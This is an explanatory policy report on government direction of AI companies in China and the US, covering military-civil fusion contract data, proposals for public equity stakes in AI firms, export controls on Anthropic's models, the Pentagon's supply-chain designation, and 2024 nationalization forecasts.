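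China owned no part of Manus or Meta, and by then Manus was based in Singapore. China's leverage probably came from the people and businesses still within its reach. Manus's founders are Chinese, and Chinese companies spend heavily on advertising with Meta, though Facebook is blocked in China. The US government has used a similar power over foreign takeovers, but in the case of U.S. Steel it was reviewing the sale of an American company.

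The order stopped a foreign company from getting Chinese technology, but it did not specify what Manus should do with that technology. Chinese founders will probably conclude that they should leave China earlier, before they have built anything the government would want to keep.

### What is civil-military fusion?

China has tried to connect its civilian and defence industries since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced civil-military fusion, also translated as military-civil fusion, in 2007. Under Xi Jinping the emphasis has shifted towards using civilian technology to strengthen the military. In 2017 he created a central commission to oversee the policy and put himself in charge.

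Chinese officials now use the term "civil-military fusion" less in public and speak instead of an "integrated national strategic system". The reasons for the change are unclear but the goals remain the same, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, adopted in October 2025, call for strengthening that system and building up unmanned and AI-enabled forces faster.

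For a civilian company, fusion mostly means permission to compete for military contracts. The company usually needs a secrecy clearance if the project is classified, a production licence if its product is on the state's list of controlled weapons and equipment, and a place on the military's register of suppliers. It can then bid for contracts that the military advertises. If it does well on one of these, it may be invited to bid for unadvertised ones, which can be more profitable than civilian sales. Registered suppliers can also get subsidies.

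### Can the military use any company it likes?

Since Trump's first term, the US government has treated fusion as a reason to distrust Chinese technology companies in general, because it believes the Chinese state can make any of them serve the military. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 partly supports this view, since it requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work. But Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that fusion was largely an aspiration, held back by bureaucracy.

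Both could be right, since a government may be able to compel a company without having a system that uses the company's abilities well. The study by McFaul and colleagues is the best test of how much the military draws on newer suppliers. It examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organizations, and the study looks closely at the 338 that won two or more.

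| Type of supplier | Number | Disclosed value of contracts | Average disclosed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| "Nontraditional vendors" | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

Nontraditional vendors are companies that don't report being state-owned, and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about 26 percent of the disclosed value. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group won 90. The leading nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a speech-processing and translation system.

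The bureaucracy has not kept newer companies out of the military market, although a strong reading of Kania and Laskai might suggest that it has. A few sell weapons. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, supplied the military's missile force with a combat drone, a kind of sale that state-owned arms makers had long kept to themselves. But most of the newer suppliers are small and win small contracts, and the established arms makers still get most of the money.

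The nontraditional vendors also won 61 percent of the contracts they are known to have bid for, almost the same as the 63 percent for state-owned companies. This is limited evidence of fair competition, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bidders, so the rates leave out bids that ranked fourth or lower.

Some of these companies are also not private in the usual sense. The study relies on what they say about their own ownership, and it classes Sichuan Tengden as nontraditional although two regional governments have invested heavily in it. Such companies may be new to the defence industry but not independent of the state.

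The study covers only a small part of Chinese military spending and includes no classified contracts. The notices that give a price total $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars on its military every year. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied public requests for bids from the same two years and found that the military was seeking AI to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data from different sources. Its classified purchases are probably more sensitive, given that it requests these capabilities publicly.

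The notices can't show whether the military compels companies to help, because it would have no reason to publish a notice if it ordered a company to do so. But 3,789 organizations bid for these contracts, which suggests that the military finds plenty of willing suppliers and seldom needs to force anyone.

DeepSeek shows why this matters for leading AI developers. Collins (2026) reported in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the US government nearly blacklisted the company in 2026 for helping China's military and intelligence services, but that the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before Trump met Xi. In October the US government barred civilian federal agencies from using DeepSeek's products. China's foreign and commerce ministries said the United States was stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese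 companies, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026).

DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so the Chinese military can run them without a contract or help from the company. Finding one in a military system would therefore be weak evidence that the state directs DeepSeek. Proof that its engineers had adapted a model for the military, or that the company had handed over users' data, would be much stronger evidence.

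## Which forms of state direction have reached American frontier AI companies?

By early December 2026, the US government had caused Anthropic to take its two best models offline and had persuaded OpenAI to limit who could use a new one. But neither company, nor any other American frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time), had announced a deal to give or sell shares to the government.

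### Proposals for public ownership

The idea of a public stake came partly from the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched it to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI. OpenAI called the paper's ideas "early and exploratory". Policymakers and AI companies would work out together how to finance the fund, so OpenAI did not commit to contributing shares.

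In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much more drastic measure, a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, it would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, including those that run data centres or make advanced robots. Large companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days. A company that failed to hand over its shares would still owe them, plus a $1 million penalty. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also wants the public to get half of the companies' equity.

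Trump showed interest within days of Sanders's first announcement. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters on 5 June (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The talks under way at the time were about shares that companies would give up voluntarily. In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of the company. Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to do the same, according to Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

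| Proposal | Who would hold the shares? | Would they carry votes? | Could companies refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wealth fund (April 2026) | A public fund, on behalf of every citizen | Not specified | Not specified; companies would help design it |
| Trump's remarks (5 June) | The government | Not specified | Yes, formally |
| Sanders's bill (18 June) | A public fund run by an independent commission | Yes | No |
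| Reported OpenAI offer (July) | A public fund, or possibly households through savings accounts | Not reported | Yes |

Private investors valued OpenAI at about $852 billion, so 5 percent of it would be worth about $43 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 5 percent of their value annually, each person would get about $6 a year. OpenAI is in no position to pay dividends, since its internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay anything soon.

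Sanders's fund would be far larger. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from the senator's office, estimates that a 5 percent annual dividend would pay everyone in the country more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but a 50 percent stake can be worth $7 trillion only if the companies are together worth $14 trillion. OpenAI would account for about 6 percent of that, so most of the value would have to come from other companies, probably including the AI businesses of the big technology firms. The release also promises that the companies, not the government, will bear the loss if they fall in value. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The fund would lose as much as the other owners, and anyone relying on its payments would lose too.

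A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a congressional list and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block decisions it considered harmful. With half the votes, it could block any proposal that needed a majority. At a company whose other shares were spread among many owners, the commission could usually choose the directors too, which would amount to nationalization. The bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call (2026).

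The voluntary proposals have not produced a deal either. Anthropic had not followed OpenAI's lead by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The government got its Intel shares in exchange for CHIPS Act grants, but a deal with AI companies would probably need a new act of Congress, according to Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*.

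### SpaceX's gift to children

SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns Elon Musk's AI business xAI, has promised shares to the public without making the state an owner. On 25 November 2026 it said it would put one new share into every active Trump Account, a type of tax-advantaged children's investment account created by a 2025 law. Musk will match the gift from his own holdings in June 2027.

About 70 million accounts exist. Lin (2026) calculates in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* that two shares in each would be worth nearly $18 billion, or $255 per child, at that day's price. The total could be much smaller, because SpaceX hasn't said whether accounts parents haven't claimed yet will count as active.

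SpaceX's existing shareholders pay for the company's half, since the new shares dilute theirs by about 0.5 percent. Musk, who owns roughly 45 percent of the company, bears nearly half of that cost. The children receive any gains, though their families generally can't sell the shares for five years or until the account's childhood period ends, whichever comes first. Donors of stock transfer it to the Treasury, which passes it on according to their instructions (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts*). The accounts are private property, and a guardian controls each one until the child turns 18.

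The gift barely changes who controls SpaceX. The company has a second class of shares with ten votes each, and Musk controls about 82 percent of all votes. Even if all the donated shares were voted the same way, the children would have about 0.2 percent of the votes.

However, the government was involved in the gift. Semafor's *SpaceX, US government discuss stock donation for Trump Accounts* (2026) reported that officials had discussed a donation with SpaceX by late June, and noted that it would help repair Musk's relationship with Trump. A company that depends on government contracts could reasonably see such a gift as a way to win goodwill. Others may also donate; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that one of Anthropic's founders was planning a large donation.

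### Early access and export controls

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to let the government review their most advanced models for 30 days before releasing them to the public. Compliance is voluntary. Trump had reportedly backed out of signing a stronger order a few weeks earlier.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign citizen access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

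Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the order to a warning from another American company. According to press reports, that company told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, and that this would let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said in a statement, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

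On 26 June the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

Commerce's legal authority for them remains in dispute. The department relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep exports away from foreign military intelligence. According to Mayer Brown, it had never treated an AI model as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying code or technology, was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that authority now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order, but the department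 has since withdrawn it, so a court may never settle the question.

During the dispute, Anthropic also committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to the Commerce letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter gives no details of this work, so outsiders can't tell whether the government gained a say over later releases.

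OpenAI received a government request rather than an order like Anthropic's. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration, without giving details, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but refusing would have looked risky because Anthropic's best models had just spent two weeks offline.

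### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon has used a different power against Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a binding finding that bars or restricts a supplier's products in government work on security grounds.

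Courts have reached different conclusions about the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, partly because the government acted under two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under the other law. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

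The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This reasoning could apply to almost any AI company, because developers routinely update their models and decide what those models will refuse to do. If other courts adopt the same reasoning, a company that sets limits on military use will have little protection from exclusion.

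### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The White House has since set deadlines for the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A court could not punish a company for missing a deadline, but doing so would displease a government that can restrict the company's exports. How much the audits matter will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether anyone publishes their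 findings.

### Can a government regulate a company it profits from?

Critics of public stakes worry that a government that profits from a company will regulate it less strictly. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that officials might hesitate to impose or enforce safety rules that would lower the value of the government's investment. If delaying a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government with 5 percent of the company would lose about $4.3 billion on paper, and one with 50 percent would lose about $43 billion.

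However, the government already has a similar interest through taxes. It takes 21 percent of a company's taxable profits, and a 5 percent stake in what remains would add only about 4 percentage points. A stake would mainly make the interest more visible, because a fall in the share price shows up on the day of the decision, while tax revenue arrives slowly and goes into the general budget. Trump would notice such a fall, since he follows the Intel stake closely enough to say that he "should be a stockbroker".

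A stake in one company also gives the government a reason to favour it over its rivals. Altman's proposal for equal stakes would largely remove that problem among the companies that take part. But the government would still profit from lenient rules for the whole industry and have a reason to protect the established companies from newcomers in which it had no stake.

Non-voting shares would keep officials from using shareholder votes to run the companies, but they would not reduce the conflict of interest, because they gain and lose value like any other shares.

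An independent fund is a better answer because its managers would not write the rules. But Sanders's commission is less independent than it sounds, since the president would nominate its members and its purpose would be to influence what the companies do. Even a well-insulated fund would give millions of voters payments from AI companies, and politicians might be reluctant to pass a law that shrinks those payments. Combining all three safeguards would considerably reduce the risk of favouritism and political interference, but the public would still have a financial interest in the industry, because the fund's purpose is to share the gains.

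Some critics would rather tax the companies. That would also give the public part of the gains, without making the government a shareholder or requiring it to decide when to sell.

David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, who still advises the White House, objected more broadly. On the morning of Trump's remarks, he warned that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He feared that the United States might beat China in AI and still end up with a Chinese-style social credit system. He was partly concerned about what Democrats would do with the shares, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*.

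The US government took Anthropic's models offline without owning any shares, and China restricted travel by DeepSeek's staff before state investors bought into the company. Sacks is right that ownership would give officials another way to press companies to serve political ends, but refusing to buy shares would do little to prevent the merger of corporate and state power that worries him. Limits on the use of export controls and procurement bans would probably do more.

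### How far does the Intel comparison hold?

The Intel stake has been profitable on paper, which makes a similar deal with AI companies look attractive, but their finances are very different from Intel's. Intel was losing money and waiting for its promised grants. Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion when it sold shares to the public in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026), more than ten times what the government agreed to provide for its Intel shares.

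The government can pressure AI companies through contracts, export controls and permission to release models. Contracts look like the weakest of the three. Anthropic sold shares after the appeals court had upheld its designation, so losing Pentagon business evidently did not deter investors. The export controls did more immediate damage because they cut off all the company's customers, American and foreign, from its best models. Informal permission takes the least government effort, and it works as long as companies believe a binding order could follow.

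The comparison is stronger on pressure. Like Intel before its deal, OpenAI had good reason to want the administration's goodwill. When news of its 5 percent offer emerged in July, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour. The timing fits that interpretation, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Altman had been promoting the idea for more than a year.

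OpenAI's documents projected total losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. If private investors stopped covering such losses, the company might need public money as badly as Intel or General Motors did, and the government could demand shares in return. NOTUS noted that the government would be more tempted to rescue a company in which it already held a stake, because it would be protecting its own investment.

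### Two forecasts from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence. He thought no startup could safely handle AI far more capable than people. He wrote that the project might not involve formal nationalization. The leading AI companies and cloud providers might instead form a joint venture with the government, or the AI companies might work with the Pentagon much as Lockheed Martin does.

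He was right that national security officials would become closely involved. The central part of his forecast has not come true, though his deadline has not passed. The leading companies still compete with one another, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public. The Pentagon has also excluded one of the strongest developers from its supply chain, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to gather the best researchers into a single national effort.

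A forecast by Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, has held up better. *Soft Nationalization* (2024) argued that as the government's security concerns grew, it would probably gain control over AI companies through a mix of policy tools rather than take full ownership of them. The early-access order, the export controls and the requests to OpenAI all fit that forecast.

The forecast of soft nationalization was easier to get right because so many different policies would qualify. Events have also been less orderly than it implied. The Commerce Department withdrew its strongest measure after 18 days, the main commitments since then have been voluntary, and a court found that one of the Pentagon's designations was punishment for speech, which has little to do with security.
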